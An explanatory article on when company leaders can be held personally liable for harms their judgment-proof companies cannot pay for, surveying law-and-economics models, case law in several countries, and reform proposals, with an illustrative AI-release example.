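# Personal liability of company leaders when the company cannot pay for the harm

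## Why a company's assets can cap its liability, and how its leaders can be sued

Personal liability of company leaders means that directors and senior managers can be made to pay with their own money, or be imprisoned, for harm connected with the company's business. It usually matters little, because people whom a company injures sue the company itself, which usually has far more money than anyone who works for it. They sue in tort, the law of wrongs for which an injured person can claim damages without relying on a contract. The prospect of paying damages also gives the company a reason to be careful. But a nuclear plant, a chemical works or a developer of powerful AI systems could conceivably cause harm worth many times everything the company owns. The victims would then not be fully compensated, and the threat of a lawsuit would give the company less reason to be careful. Whether holding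 its leaders personally liable can restore that incentive is a long-running dispute in company law.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could order. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take all their assets. Their liability is truncated, meaning that it rises with the harm only up to the value of their assets.

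In the model, x is the cost of the care a party takes, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss if the accident happens. More care lowers p(x), with diminishing effect. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)L, the cost of precautions plus the expected loss. Suppose the party must pay for every accident it causes but owns only y, which is less than L. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimises x + p(x)y instead. Each extra dollar of care saves the party less than it saves everyone together, so the party takes too little care, and below some level of assets it takes none.

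A company with $100 million in assets might run a plant that has a 2 per cent chance of an accident costing other people $2 billion. A $5 million safety system that cut the chance to 1 per cent would reduce the expected harm by $20 million, so it would be well worth having. But the company can lose only its $100 million, so the system would reduce its own expected loss by just $1 million and would be a waste of the company's money.

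This example assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for the harm even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The problem is milder under that rule because taking proper care removes the liability. If the same company had $300 million and a negligence rule required the safety system, it would spend the $5 million to avoid an expected $6 million in damages. Under strict liability, it would not buy the system, because doing so would reduce its expected damages by only $3 million. With $100 million, it would not buy the system under either rule.

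When a company's assets cap its liability, it may take too little care and also take on activities it should avoid. Shavell imagines an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses only because the utility itself can lose no more than $100 million. Liability insurance does not reliably solve the problem. Someone with $30,000 in assets who buys $100,000 of liability coverage spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on other people, and may sensibly decline to buy it. Parties that do insure have better reason to avoid activities that are not worth the risk, but they may become less careful if the insurer cannot monitor their precautions.

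### Who owns the company and who runs it

The injurer in this model both chooses the precautions and loses the assets, but in a company those roles often fall to different people. Shareholders supply the capital and elect the directors. According to *Unpacking Limited Liability* (Thompson, 1994), they also vote on fundamental changes but otherwise leave management alone. Directors sit on the board, which appoints and supervises the officers. Officers, such as the chief executive, run the company day to day. One person can hold all three positions, as founders often do. That person then chooses the risks and owns much of what the company stands to lose, whereas a hired chief executive may own very little of it.

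Under limited liability, none of these people owes the company's debts merely because of their role. When the company's assets run out, its creditors cannot simply claim a shareholder's house or a director's savings. The rule has covered torts in the United States for more than a century. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, report general agreement that it encourages excessive risk-taking, which is conventionally accepted as a trade-off for raising capital efficiently. A bank can charge for the risk before it lends, but people who live downwind of a chemical plant have no chance to do so. For that reason, Glynn (2004) argues in *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* that the rule's drawbacks are most pronounced in tort.

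Sources disagree somewhat about how far managers are protected. Thompson describes the corporate form as a shield for shareholders, officers and directors alike, which covers even some of their own acts in the company's name. The British Columbia Law Institute's *Report on Non-Statutory Liability of Directors and Officers* (2026) reserves the term "limited liability" for shareholders and treats it as a common mistake to think that the rule protects managers from liability for their own wrongs. Both accept that leaders do not owe the company's debts just because they lead it, but they differ on how much of what a leader does at work counts as the leader's own act, which is the hard question in the case law.

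Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", meaning they disregard the company and make the people behind it pay, typically because someone used the company as a sham. This is a poor tool for cases where the company cannot pay for the harm. Glynn finds the decisions unpredictable and notes that courts almost never pierce the veil merely because a shareholder was in control.

### Three routes to a leader

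When a wrongdoer cannot pay, the law usually holds a larger party liable. Employers, for example, are vicariously liable for their employees' wrongs, which means they are liable even when they are not at fault themselves. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) bases the standard argument for this rule on the likelihood that employees have too little money to pay. If a disaster bankrupts the company, the remaining option is to sue individuals. This can be done in three ways, which differ in who brings the case and who gets the money.

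The company can sue its own leaders for breaching duties they owe to it. One is Delaware's Caremark duty to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's central legal and safety risks. Since boards rarely want to sue themselves, shareholders may bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Any recovery goes to the company, so injured people benefit only as creditors with a claim on whatever it has. Leaders are also strongly protected from such suits. *The Curious Case of Directors' and Officers' Liability for Supervision and Management* (Petrin, 2010) explains that Delaware courts broadly defer to business decisions and, even where they do not, require gross negligence, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness.

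Regulators and prosecutors can act under statutes that make leaders liable for particular failures, from unpaid wages to pollution, in some cases without proof of intent or carelessness. The responsible corporate officer doctrine, for instance, allows American courts to convict an officer who had authority to prevent a violation and did not. Fines do little for victims, but prosecutors can also seek prison sentences, whose severity does not depend on the defendant's wealth. Kraakman reports an argument by the economists Polinsky and Shavell that criminal penalties for employees may be appropriate because people with few assets have little to fear from civil suits or from punishment by their employer.

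Finally, the injured person can sue the leader directly for the leader's own tort. The money goes straight to the victim, so this is the closest substitute for a suit against a company that cannot pay. Courts disagree about this route more than about the others.

### Taking part in a tort, and failing to supervise

People are liable for the torts they commit, even when acting for an employer. In *Lobato v. Pay Less Drug Stores* (1958), a US federal appeals court stated the usual rule for company officers. An officer is liable for directing or actively taking part in a tort, or in an act from which a tort may reasonably be expected to follow, but not merely for holding the position. The victim may sue the company, the officer or both, but cannot recover more than the loss in total. An officer or director can take part without being at the scene. Petrin cites decisions in which it was enough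 that a director voted for the harmful measure, or that an officer was the "guiding spirit" behind it.

The British Columbia Law Institute compared Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. It found that in all five countries, holding office does not by itself make a leader liable, but a leader who commits or orders an intentional wrong, such as fraud or trespass, is liable. Liability for negligence is less clear, for example when an engineer skips a safety check and someone dies, and the chief executive neither ordered this nor knew of it but would have known with a decent system of supervision.

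The family might have a case in California. The state's supreme court held in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986) that a resident could sue the directors of her condominium association over poor lighting after an intruder attacked her. Directors there can be liable if they knew, or reasonably should have known, that a hazard under their control could injure the plaintiff, and negligently failed to deal with it. Delaware courts require "active" negligence and do not hold directors liable for simply failing to act.

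The other American decisions that Petrin collects are split. Courts have allowed claims against mall officers who cut security to raise profits before a shooting, and against a supervisor who had failed to train the operator of a trenching machine that killed someone. Other courts refused to hold the president of a helicopter company liable for not supervising a mechanic whose work led to a crash, or the president of another company for not supervising the manager in charge of a condominium complex's water supply. Several of the successes are only rulings that a claim could go forward, not final judgments, and all the supervision and management cases in the collection concern companies with few owners. The tests do not formally change with the size of the company, but proving what the head of a very large company should have noticed about one engineer is likely to be harder than proving what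 a leader should have noticed about an employee who works nearby.

Petrin thinks the courts that allow these claims are mistaken, because directors don't owe strangers a duty to manage carefully in the way that everyone owes strangers a duty to drive carefully. A director has a duty to manage carefully only because the company exists, and owes it to the company, which in turn owes care to the public. Bad supervision also harms people only indirectly, through someone else's act. On this view, the victim has a claim against the company alone, unless the leader meant to cause harm. Where a leader does personally owe a duty to outsiders, Petrin would require at least gross negligence for liability.

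Petrin's position has two weaknesses here, although it is tidy as an account of legal categories. First, sending victims back to the company does little for them if the company has no money, and Petrin concedes that a wider duty would give them more assets to claim against. Second, under the *Restatements of Agency*, influential summaries of American law, an agent who neglects duties to an employer is generally not liable for a stranger's purely financial loss, but may be liable if the neglect leads to physical injury. Petrin's position is therefore weaker for disasters that kill people.

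Canadian law is no clearer. One line of cases, starting with a 1995 Ontario Court of Appeal decision, protects leaders acting for the company unless their conduct was itself a tort or served a separate interest. Another, starting with a 1999 decision of the same court, makes leaders liable for their own torts even when they were pursuing the company's interests in good faith. An Alberta judge wrote in 2024 that the law had been "a mess for at least a quarter century". The UK Supreme Court set a clearer rule that year in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed*, a trademark case. Directors get no special protection, but a director who causes the company to commit a tort is liable as an accessory only if the director knew the essential facts that made the act wrongful. The claim against the two directors failed because they had not known those facts. A chief executive who never heard about the missing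 safety check would presumably have the same defence to a claim of that type.

The British Columbia Law Institute proposes a middle position, in which courts would ask separately whether the leader, as opposed to the company, had a close enough relationship with the victim to owe a personal duty of care. Control over the company would not be enough by itself, and acting in good faith for the company would not be a complete defence. The Institute also recommends that leaders not be liable merely for authorising a lawful activity during which the company commits a tort.

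Its own example shows that this leaves much open. A mining company learns that tree roots may break the dam that holds back its waste. The directors have the trees removed, knowing that this could cause erosion, and order work to prevent it. A landslide damages a nearby settlement before the work is complete. Removing the trees was lawful, which favours the directors. But the Institute's reasoning makes an exception for activities that foreseeably lead to harm, and these directors had foreseen the erosion. Claimants could make a similar argument against leaders who studied a danger closely and went ahead anyway.

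### What a leader's fortune adds

The Institute reports that few of these suits succeed in Canada. Plaintiffs bring them anyway, partly to pressure the people who decide whether to settle, and partly in the hope of another source of money if the company cannot pay. Petrin similarly observes that most attempts in the United States come when the company is insolvent and its leaders are rich or insured. Bankruptcy law halts suits against the company but does not generally protect its solvent directors and officers.

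Being able to sue a leader as well as the company can matter a great deal when the harm is of moderate size. In 1991 a federal court in Missouri held the president of a reinsurance management firm personally liable for $132.3 million, for carelessly evaluating and monitoring the risks the firm took on for a client. In an Ontario case, a finance executive had to pay a bank $1.9 million for misstatements about a company that the bank could no longer sue.

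In a catastrophe, however, leaders' personal wealth would add little to what victims recover. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an accident does $300 billion of harm and the company has $40 billion in assets and insurance. Victims would recover 13.3 cents on the dollar. If they also collected the entire fortune of a chief executive worth $2 billion, with nothing going to lawyers, they would recover 14 cents. Ten more leaders with $50 million each would add about a sixth of a cent. Covering the full $260 billion shortfall would take 130 fortunes the size of the chief executive's. A few founders are worth far more than $2 billion on paper, but any of that wealth held as stock in the company that caused the accident will be worth little or nothing by the time the company cannot pay.

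For harm this large, personal liability would compensate victims for almost none of their losses, so the case for it has to rest on deterrence. The chief executive in the example is even more judgment-proof than the company, and in Shavell's terms would treat a $300 billion disaster as a $2 billion one. But that $2 billion is everything the executive owns, and the executive can decide whether the company buys the safety system. If the threat of liability led to precautions that cut the chance of the accident by one percentage point, expected harm would fall by $3 billion, which is more than the executive's entire fortune.

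## The case for holding leaders personally liable

Personal liability can deter harm only if it changes what companies do. An old result in economics suggests that it might not, because companies and their employees can use contracts to shift the cost of a penalty from one to the other. So it may not matter whether a court fines a chemical company or the manager who runs its plant. Much of the economic case for penalising individuals is about when this result does not hold.

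### When it does not matter who pays the fine

*The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) models a firm that employs someone to manage its environmental risks. The employee decides how careful to be, the firm decides how much to produce, and both decisions affect the damage if there is an accident. The paper compares fining the firm the amount of the damage with fining the employee the same amount. Under its starting assumptions, either fine alone leads to efficient levels of care and production.

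Suppose the fine is $1 million, and a careful manager has a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year, against 3 per cent for a careless one. If the firm pays the fine, carelessness adds $20,000 a year to its expected fines, so it will tie the manager's pay to care, for example with a bonus for a clean safety record. If the manager pays, the manager has reason to be careful without a bonus, but the firm will have to pay about $10,000 more in salary to cover the remaining 1 per cent risk. If the firm then expands production in a way that makes accidents worse, it will have to raise the salary again. The two fines therefore have the same effect, and imposing both in full would lead to too much precaution.

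Economists call this the equivalence principle. Segerson and Tietenberg list what it requires. The firm must be able to see how careful the employee is or tie pay to results. Pay must also respond to the risks that the firm itself takes, and the firm must be free to adjust pay far enough. The fine must be the right size, and both the firm and the employee must have enough money to pay.

They believed that environmental cases break each of these conditions to some degree, and the remedy depends on which one fails. Contamination may come to light years after the responsible employee has left, when the firm can no longer cut that person's pay. A fine on the employee then works better than a fine on the firm. If employees cannot get a raise when the firm takes bigger risks, it is better to fine the firm. If pay can adjust in neither way, both the employee and the firm need a penalty. Fines must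 also be larger when violators often escape. If regulators catch one violation in four, the efficient fine is four times the damage, which fewer violators can afford.

When a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, its liability is in effect limited to what it can pay, so it has too little reason to reward careful managers. But Segerson and Tietenberg point out that individuals usually own less than their employers, so a fine on the manager may exceed what the manager can pay even sooner.

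Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, models an owner who hires a worker to prevent accidents when nobody knows in advance how much money the worker will have. Earlier models required the owner to leave the worker with enough to pay any fine. Pommey drops that requirement because regulators generally cannot see the contract and the owner gains by leaving the worker short. Any part of the fine that the worker cannot pay goes unpaid, so each share that a regulator moves from the owner to the worker lowers the total that the two expect to pay, and the worker takes less care. In this model, a regulator who wants as few accidents as possible should therefore fine only the owner.

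If two partners share the work of prevention and either may be unable to pay, they can arrange to keep their money with whichever of them faces the smaller fine. The regulator then does best to split the fine almost equally, with somewhat more on the partner who tends to be richer.

The result about owners and workers counts against personal liability only if the company could pay the whole penalty, since moving part of it to an executive with less money would then weaken the penalty. Pommey assumes that the owner never runs out of money. Once a disaster has used up everything a company has, whatever a leader pays comes on top of what the company pays. A personal penalty should therefore add to the company's liability instead of replacing part of it, and it should fall on people who still have something to lose.

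### A careless employee at a solvent company

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, analysed the case where the company can pay for the harm but the employee cannot. The employee could be anyone from an oil tanker captain to a chief executive. In their main example, an accident does $500,000 of harm and has a 4 per cent chance of happening if the employee is careless and a 1 per cent chance if the employee is careful. Taking care requires effort that the employee values at $2,000 and reduces the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000, so it is well worth taking. The employee also needs $30,000 a year to make the job worth doing.

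The company is strictly liable for the harm, so it wants a careful employee. Its harshest penalty is to withhold the year's wages after an accident. To attract a careful employee on those terms, it has to offer $32,323, which is worth $30,000 to the employee after allowing for the effort of taking care and the 1 per cent chance of losing the wage. A careless employee would avoid the effort and still collect the wage 96 per cent of the time, which is worth $31,030, so the employee is better off being careless even under the harshest penalty.

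Now suppose the state fines the employee $100,000 after an accident. The wage has to rise to $33,333 to make up for the risk of the fine. At that wage the job is worth $30,000 to a careful employee and only $28,000 to a careless one, so the employee takes care. The company's expected costs for a year of the employee's work are then as follows.

| | No fine | $100,000 fine; company liable for $500,000 | $100,000 fine; company liable for $400,000 |
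|---|---|---|---|
| Does the employee take care? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected wages | $30,000 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Expected damages | $20,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $50,000 | $38,000 | $37,000 |

The company is better off when the state can fine its employee, even though it has to pay higher wages. Polinsky and Shavell would also deduct the fine from the company's damages, as in the last column. Otherwise the company would in effect pay for part of the harm twice, once in damages and once in wages, and its prices would be too high. There would be little reason to make that deduction for a company that could not pay its damages in full.

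The fine in the example is larger than it needs to be. Taking care costs $2,000 and lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points, so the employee will take care if an accident would cost them at least $66,667. Lost wages make up about half of that, so a fine of $34,000 would be enough, although the harm is $500,000. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to deter catastrophes, because a penalty much smaller than the harm can still change someone's decision if it outweighs their own reason for being careless.

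However, this is easier in the example because it allows only two levels of care. In the general model, employees can take more or less care, and they take the efficient amount only if their penalty for an accident is as large as the harm it causes. Smaller penalties produce more care than no penalty, but still too little.

Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state could take $100,000 from an employee when the company could not, because courts can jail people who do not pay a criminal fine. Offenders therefore have a strong incentive to use up their savings and borrow from friends and relatives. People who lose a civil suit to their employer usually face no such threat, and their assets may be hard to find. The company can dismiss them, but they may get another job. It may also never learn who caused the accident, especially if a team was responsible. Making the company pay more than the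 harm would not generally solve this, since it already wants its employees to be careful but lacks the means to ensure that they are.

Polinsky and Shavell turn to prison because even the state cannot collect more than a person has or will earn. Prison is expensive to run, and society loses the prisoner's work, so they would punish employees only for negligence while keeping the company strictly liable. As it does for companies, a negligence rule gives employees a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability would, and if the threat works, nobody goes to prison.

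This argument depends on courts being able to tell whether an employee was careful. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that courts' mistakes weaken it, because employees who fear being wrongly convicted may take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities.

### A company with nothing more to lose

The company in that example can pay the whole $500,000 and wants its employee to be careful, but a judgment-proof company may not want this. Suppose the company owned only $50,000. Care would then save it $1,500 by reducing its expected damages from $2,000 to $500. Because it would have to pay the employee $2,000 more to take care, it would rather have a careless employee.

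The $100,000 fine would still work even if the company paid wages whether or not there was an accident. A careless employee would want $34,000 to take the job, including $4,000 for the risk of the fine. A careful one would want $33,000. With expected damages added, carelessness would cost the company $36,000 and care $33,500. The fine makes the company prefer care because the company pays for it through higher wages, before an accident has used up its money. It works only if the employee has $100,000 to lose.

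Mullin and Snyder (2005) reach a similar conclusion about deliberate wrongdoing in *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification*. In their model, a crime benefits the company, but the employee would rather not commit it, so the company has to pay the employee to do it. The government sometimes fails to convict a guilty company and sometimes convicts an honest one. For the judgment-proof case, they assume the company has no money except what the crime brings in.

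To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that a crime brings in $10 million, and that the employee wants $1 million for committing it and has $5 million in savings. For simplicity, the employee here is indifferent to risk, although Mullin and Snyder's employee is risk-averse. If the government convicts the company, it seizes the $10 million, so the company can pay the employee only if it escapes conviction. If the government fines only the company, the company can offer the employee enough to commit the crime when the chance of escape is above 10 per cent, because a 10 per cent chance of $10 million is worth $1 million.

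If a conviction also costs the employee the $5 million in savings, the company has to compensate for that risk too, and it can do so only if the chance of escape is above 40 per cent. So a fine on the company is enough when the chance of escape is below 10 per cent. Between 10 and 40 per cent, the crime will go ahead unless the employee also faces a penalty. Above 40 per cent, neither fine prevents the crime. The middle range disappears if the employee has no savings and no reason to fear prison.

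Companies might try to undo such penalties by promising to reimburse the employee (indemnification). Whether the law allows such promises makes no difference in Mullin and Snyder's judgment-proof case, because the government has already seized everything the company could have used to keep them. This assumes that the company has put no money beyond the government's reach. An insurance policy bought before the conviction could provide such money, but Mullin and Snyder left insurance for later work.

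They find that a ban on indemnification usually does more harm than good if the company is solvent. Honest companies and their employees sometimes face fines by mistake. An honest company can cheaply promise to cover its employees' fines because they are rare. If the law forbids that promise, risk-averse employees will want higher pay all the time to make up for a small chance of a large loss. A guilty company expects a conviction much more often, so paying its employees in advance costs it little more than reimbursing them afterwards. The ban therefore burdens honest companies more, relative to what the fine already costs them, and might drive some out of business.

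The one exception arises when prosecutors offer to reduce an employee's fine in return for evidence against the company. An employee whose company will pay the fine has no reason to accept, but if the law forbids indemnification, even a very small fine can be enough to get the evidence. Such a small fine costs honest companies almost nothing, and it makes crime less attractive because a guilty company has to worry about what its employees could reveal. The argument seems most useful when applied to subordinates who could show what a chief executive knew.

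Mullin and Snyder's model is harder to apply to chief executives. The employee in the model gains nothing from the crime except what the company pays, whereas many chief executives own shares and profit directly from the company's risks. A penalty on them has to outweigh that profit as well.

### Making the people in charge pay

In the models, "the employee" is a single person whose identity is obvious. Real companies have thousands of employees, and someone has to decide which of them should be liable. Glynn would hold the highest-ranking officers vicariously liable for the company's torts and for violations of statutes that resemble torts. Victims would not have to prove that an officer had done anything wrong, so they would not need to show what the head of a large company should have noticed about one engineer.

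The proposal covers the top named officer, such as the chief executive or president. It also covers other officers with final executive authority over part of the business, perhaps a finance chief or the head of a division, but only for torts within that part. Anyone else who performs an officer's role in running the company is also liable, whatever their title. If more than one person qualifies, a victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

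The rule would not make directors liable for what they do as board members, or shareholders liable merely as shareholders. It would also exclude lower-level managers and ordinary employees, although anyone remains liable for their own torts. Officers would not owe the company's contractual debts, since lenders can protect themselves in advance. Liability would fall on whoever was an officer when the wrongful conduct took place, so an officer could not escape it by resigning before the harm came to light.

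Glynn expects personal liability to give officers a selfish reason to make sure the company can pay for harm, not to make them pay most of the damages themselves. Officers would bargain for protection before they take the job or approve a risky project. They can demand money for safety monitoring, insist that the company keep enough capital to cover claims, have it buy more liability insurance, and ask a controlling shareholder to guarantee their losses. If this works, victims get paid from the capital, insurance or guarantee, and officers rarely have to use their own money.

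This is also why Glynn thinks the rule would be harder to evade than rules aimed at shareholders. A parent company can now put a dangerous plant in a subsidiary with few assets, and if there is a disaster, it loses only what it invested there. Under Glynn's rule, the subsidiary would still have a chief executive, who would refuse to run the plant without insurance or a guarantee from the parent. To avoid liability as a controlling shareholder, a large investor could become a lender and keep much of the same influence by contract, but someone would still have to run the business.

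Glynn's rule covers whoever really gives the orders, so appointing a figurehead with no money would not protect a company's real leaders. A real chief executive might risk their wealth for a high enough salary, but Glynn doubts that many people able to run a large business would. Companies could also contract dangerous work out to small firms whose owners have little wealth, but they would have to give up direct control of the work. Some activities, such as making chemicals, also need too much equipment for a firm with almost no assets.

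Glynn has no direct test of these predictions, which seem most plausible for harms that insurers will cover. Glynn concedes that officers could not absorb catastrophic losses but argues that such losses are uncommon. An executive facing a potential harm of $300 billion could demand better precautions or refuse to go ahead, but probably could not find enough insurance. Critics also worry that officers would refuse too often, an objection Glynn answers at length.

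In *Against Limited Liability* (2026), the law professor Lynn LoPucki makes a similar argument but looks beyond officers. LoPucki points out that no generally applicable American law requires companies to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance, so owners can choose how much their company will have available for the people it injures. LoPucki names artificial intelligence, virus laboratories and climate manipulation among the activities whose operators will be unable to pay for the damage they do.

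LoPucki's proposed federal statute would make the people who control a company liable for its torts, even if they own no shares. Like Glynn, LoPucki defines control as actual control, and the statute would hold liable whoever had it at the time of the wrongful act. A founder who took a dangerous shortcut and then sold the company would still be liable. To stop controllers from using foreign law to avoid liability, the statute would make them accept the authority of American courts as a condition of doing business in the United States.

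LoPucki cites an estimate by Michael Simkovic, another law professor, that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto other people in 2017, about a fifth of American GDP. If that is even roughly right, the problem is enormous. But this estimate of the cost of limited liability gives little indication of how much of that cost controller liability would remove.

In Canada, Elie and Ed Waitzer (2026), in *Corporate executives should have more personal liability for a company's actions*, call for a "principled and narrow" exception to limited liability for people who control a company as owners or managers. Elie Waitzer is a class-action lawyer, and Ed Waitzer formerly chaired the Ontario Securities Commission. They would keep the protection for ordinary shareholders, who cannot direct the company, and make the exception for controllers because they have full access to information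 about the company and can change what it does. Their main example is the chemical company DuPont. They list unregulated use of AI, along with climate change and toxic chemicals, among the risks that make the exception urgent.

They expect little from Canadian legislators and want courts to take the lead. Glynn also thinks courts could act without new legislation, by extending employers' vicarious liability to top officers. LoPucki instead relies on Congress.

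The Waitzers do not make clear how much fault they would require. They write that people injured by an intentional corporate wrong should have redress, which suggests a rule for leaders who knew what they were doing. But they also compare controllers to keepers of dangerous animals, who are strictly liable under the common law. Strict liability would cover a chief executive who never heard about the missing safety check, but a rule for knowing wrongdoing would not. Polinsky and Shavell's analysis favours a negligence standard, which falls between the two, at least for people who could never pay for the harm.

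### What liability does to a release decision

In an example with invented numbers, an AI developer worth $100 billion is about to release a powerful new system. A safety rule forbids the release, but the chief executive could go ahead anyway. The release has a 95 per cent chance of going well and adding $20 billion to the company's value, and a 5 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of harm and wiping the company out.

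The expected harm is $100 billion and the expected gain is $19 billion, so the release is a very bad idea overall. But the shareholders can lose only the $100 billion the company is worth. Their expected loss is $5 billion, which leaves them $14 billion ahead.

The chief executive owns 1 per cent of the company, has $500 million in other assets, and cares only about the expected amount of money. Here is what the release is worth to the chief executive under three rules.

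| Rule | Expected gain on shares | Expected personal penalty | Value of releasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal liability | $140m | $0 | +$140m |
| A disaster also takes the other $500m | $140m | $25m | +$115m |
| $500m penalty for breaking the safety rule, with a 50% chance of detection | $140m | $250m | −$110m |

Liability for the disaster barely changes the chief executive's decision, because the chance of having to pay is only one in twenty. It would stop the release only if the chief executive had more than $2.8 billion outside the company. A penalty for breaking the rule can apply even if nothing goes wrong, so the same $500 million is enough if the chance of detection is above 28 per cent.

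A penalty imposed before a disaster can also take the chief executive's shares while they still have value. If detection meant losing everything, including the shares, the value of releasing would fall to minus $680 million.

The example assumes that a suitable safety rule already exists, that it is clear enough to enforce, and that obeying it would prevent the disaster. It also assumes that detection is equally likely whether or not harm follows. In practice, investigators would probably look much harder after a disaster than after a successful launch, and if they rarely looked before a disaster, most of the advantage would disappear. The example also assumes that the chief executive decides alone and knows the odds more precisely than anyone would in practice.

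Some of the simplifications make personal liability look weaker than it might be. Most people would dislike a 5 per cent chance of losing their entire fortune more than the expected loss suggests. They might also care about their reputation, the victims, or surviving the disaster themselves. On the other hand, the example leaves out the fear that a competitor will release first, and liability would deter a larger shareholder less. For a founder with 10 per cent of the company, releasing would be worth $1.4 billion, so even a certain penalty of $500 million would not be enough to deter them.

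The example also assumes that nobody compensates the chief executive for the penalty. The other shareholders expect to gain almost $13.9 billion from the release. A bonus of slightly more than $110 million, less than 1 per cent of that gain, would make the chief executive willing to go ahead despite the $500 million penalty. Even if detection meant losing everything, including the bonus, a bonus of about $1.4 billion would be enough.

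The equivalence principle applies here too. A company that could not pay for a disaster can still easily afford a bonus beforehand to compensate its leader for the risk of a fine. A financial penalty on the leader may therefore deter very little if the shareholders want the risk and are free to pay such a bonus. The threat of prison should be harder to offset. Polinsky and Shavell's model assumes that enough extra pay would make up for the risk of a sentence, and some people would probably accept it. But an executive who already has $500 million might want an enormous amount of money to accept a serious chance of several years in prison.

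## The case for leaving liability with the company

Most opponents of personal liability accept that a company with too few assets has too little reason to be careful, but they doubt that threatening the people who run it is a good remedy. In their view, managers are badly placed to bear a large and uncertain risk. Those who felt threatened would avoid useful work or leave, and their replacements might be more reckless.

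### Managers make poor insurers

Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, defend limited liability on economic grounds. In a passage from their 1991 book, quoted by Glynn, they argue against making an exception for managers. A manager who might be liable for injuring thousands of people probably could not pass all of that risk on to someone else. Shareholders can spread their savings over many companies, but a manager has one job and one fortune. Companies would therefore have to pay managers more, and managers would avoid risky activities. Easterbrook and Fischel see no guarantee that society would lose less from this caution than it now loses from recklessness.

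Suppose a manager with $10 million in savings is considering a project that should add $30 million to the value of a $200 million company. The project also has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that would do $500 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is $5 million, so the project is well worth doing. But an accident would bankrupt the company, and under personal liability the manager would then lose all $10 million, an expected loss of $100,000. If the manager owns 0.3 per cent of the company, the project adds only about $83,000 to the expected value of those shares, so the manager will turn it down.

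A $20,000 bonus would change the manager's decision if the manager cared only about the average outcome and the board knew about the project. But the manager may be the only person who knows that the company passed it up. Most people would also want far more than $100,000 to accept a one in a hundred chance of losing everything they own.

Wagner, in *Officers' and Directors' Liability Under German Law*, worries that German managers face the full downside of the business without receiving its gains. They are liable without limit for simple negligence and have to prove that they were careful. But he calls the rule a Potemkin village because insurance and weak enforcement soften it so much in practice.

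Glynn replies that the person who first bears a risk need not finally bear the loss. If the protections that officers negotiate are effective, victims would be paid from the company's capital, a shareholder's guarantee or insurance before an officer's savings. Even if those sources fell short, victims would probably settle for less than the officer's total wealth to avoid the cost and uncertainty of a personal bankruptcy. Glynn thinks the small remaining risk is useful, because a fully protected officer would have less reason to keep watching for danger.

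This answer works well for a harm of $50 million but poorly for a harm of $300 billion that no insurer would cover. Once the company is bankrupt, the only outside protection left is a guarantee from a rich parent or controlling shareholder, which most companies do not have. Glynn also concedes that officers may be worse than victims at bearing a massive loss if the victims' losses are spread thinly over many people. The part of the answer that still holds is that officers can demand precautions.

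### Whether managers are already too cautious

Some scholars think personal liability is unnecessary because managers are cautious anyway. In a bankruptcy they would lose their jobs, and their years of experience with one company would become much less valuable. Glynn accepts this for middle managers but not for top officers. Stock options pay off when the share price rises and cost their holder nothing extra when it collapses. Top officers can also collect their rewards years before a hidden danger is discovered, and they change jobs often. Glynn cites one study in which turnover among chief executives rose by 53 per cent between 1995 and 2001, and another in which corporate insiders sold about $66 billion of stock just before their companies' share prices plunged.

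Hansmann and Kraakman oppose managerial liability, but they too doubt that managers give any weight to a catastrophe that might bankrupt the company in ten or twenty years, except through its effect on today's share price. The argument about pay does not depend on insurance, so it is just as strong for harms that nobody will insure. It is weaker where the danger is immediate and could kill the managers or end their careers.

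Officers might also protect themselves at other people's expense. A chief executive who could lose their own house, but who pays for only a small part of a safety programme, may spend too much on safety. Glynn expects several things to limit this. Controlling shareholders would push for profitable risks, and investors could take over a company that wasted money and replace its officers. Officers whose pay is linked to the share price would bear some of the cost of excessive caution. Outside directors, who sit on the board without working for the company, would also resist overspending.

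Those forces are less reassuring when the company could not pay for the harm. They work by making officers share the interests of shareholders, but shareholders in such a company want too much risk. A controlling shareholder who can talk an officer out of wasteful safety spending can also talk them out of necessary spending. Any reason to believe these pressures would prevent excessive caution is therefore also a reason to doubt that personal liability would prevent a catastrophe.

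### Who would still take the job

Hansmann and Kraakman expect a manager without insurance to overspend on safety or, more probably, to resign. If the potential harm far exceeds the manager's wealth, they think the manager might instead demand a very high salary and let the company take extreme risks, knowing that most of the damages would be uncollectable.

Glynn finds that second possibility highly improbable, since officers of large companies quickly become rich and have a lot to lose. Glynn also thinks that if the company had taken precautions and bought insurance, an officer would have to greatly overestimate the danger to give up a well-paid job. Resignation is more plausible when no insurance is available, because an officer can then see the danger without exaggerating it.

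A resignation is not always a bad result. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that it could be an advantage if unlimited shareholder liability drove some small, hazardous firms out of business, because the firms' victims are in effect subsidising them. The same reasoning applies to a chief executive who refuses to run a plant that does more harm than good. The objection that personal liability leads executives to resign is stronger when the activity is worthwhile, or when the board finds someone else to do the job.

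The replacement may be less suitable than the person who left. Two equally able candidates might each stand to lose $20 million in a disaster. One puts the chance at 2 per cent a year and wants $400,000 in extra pay. The other puts it at 0.1 per cent and wants $20,000. A board concerned only with cost will hire the second, who will also see less reason to spend money on precautions. Shareholders would have a reason to pay extra for the more worried candidate if the company could pay for its disasters, but they have much less reason when it cannot.

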